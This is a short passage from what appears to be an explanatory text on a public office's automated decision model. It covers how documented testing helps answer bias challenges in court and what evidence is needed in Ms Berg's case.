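Documented testing should therefore count when someone challenges the system, for example, arguing that the model is biased or that the office should stop using it. It can also persuade a court to annul one decision instead of halting the whole service. In Ms Berg's case, the office will need the discharge letter, the official's note and a letter that connects the two.
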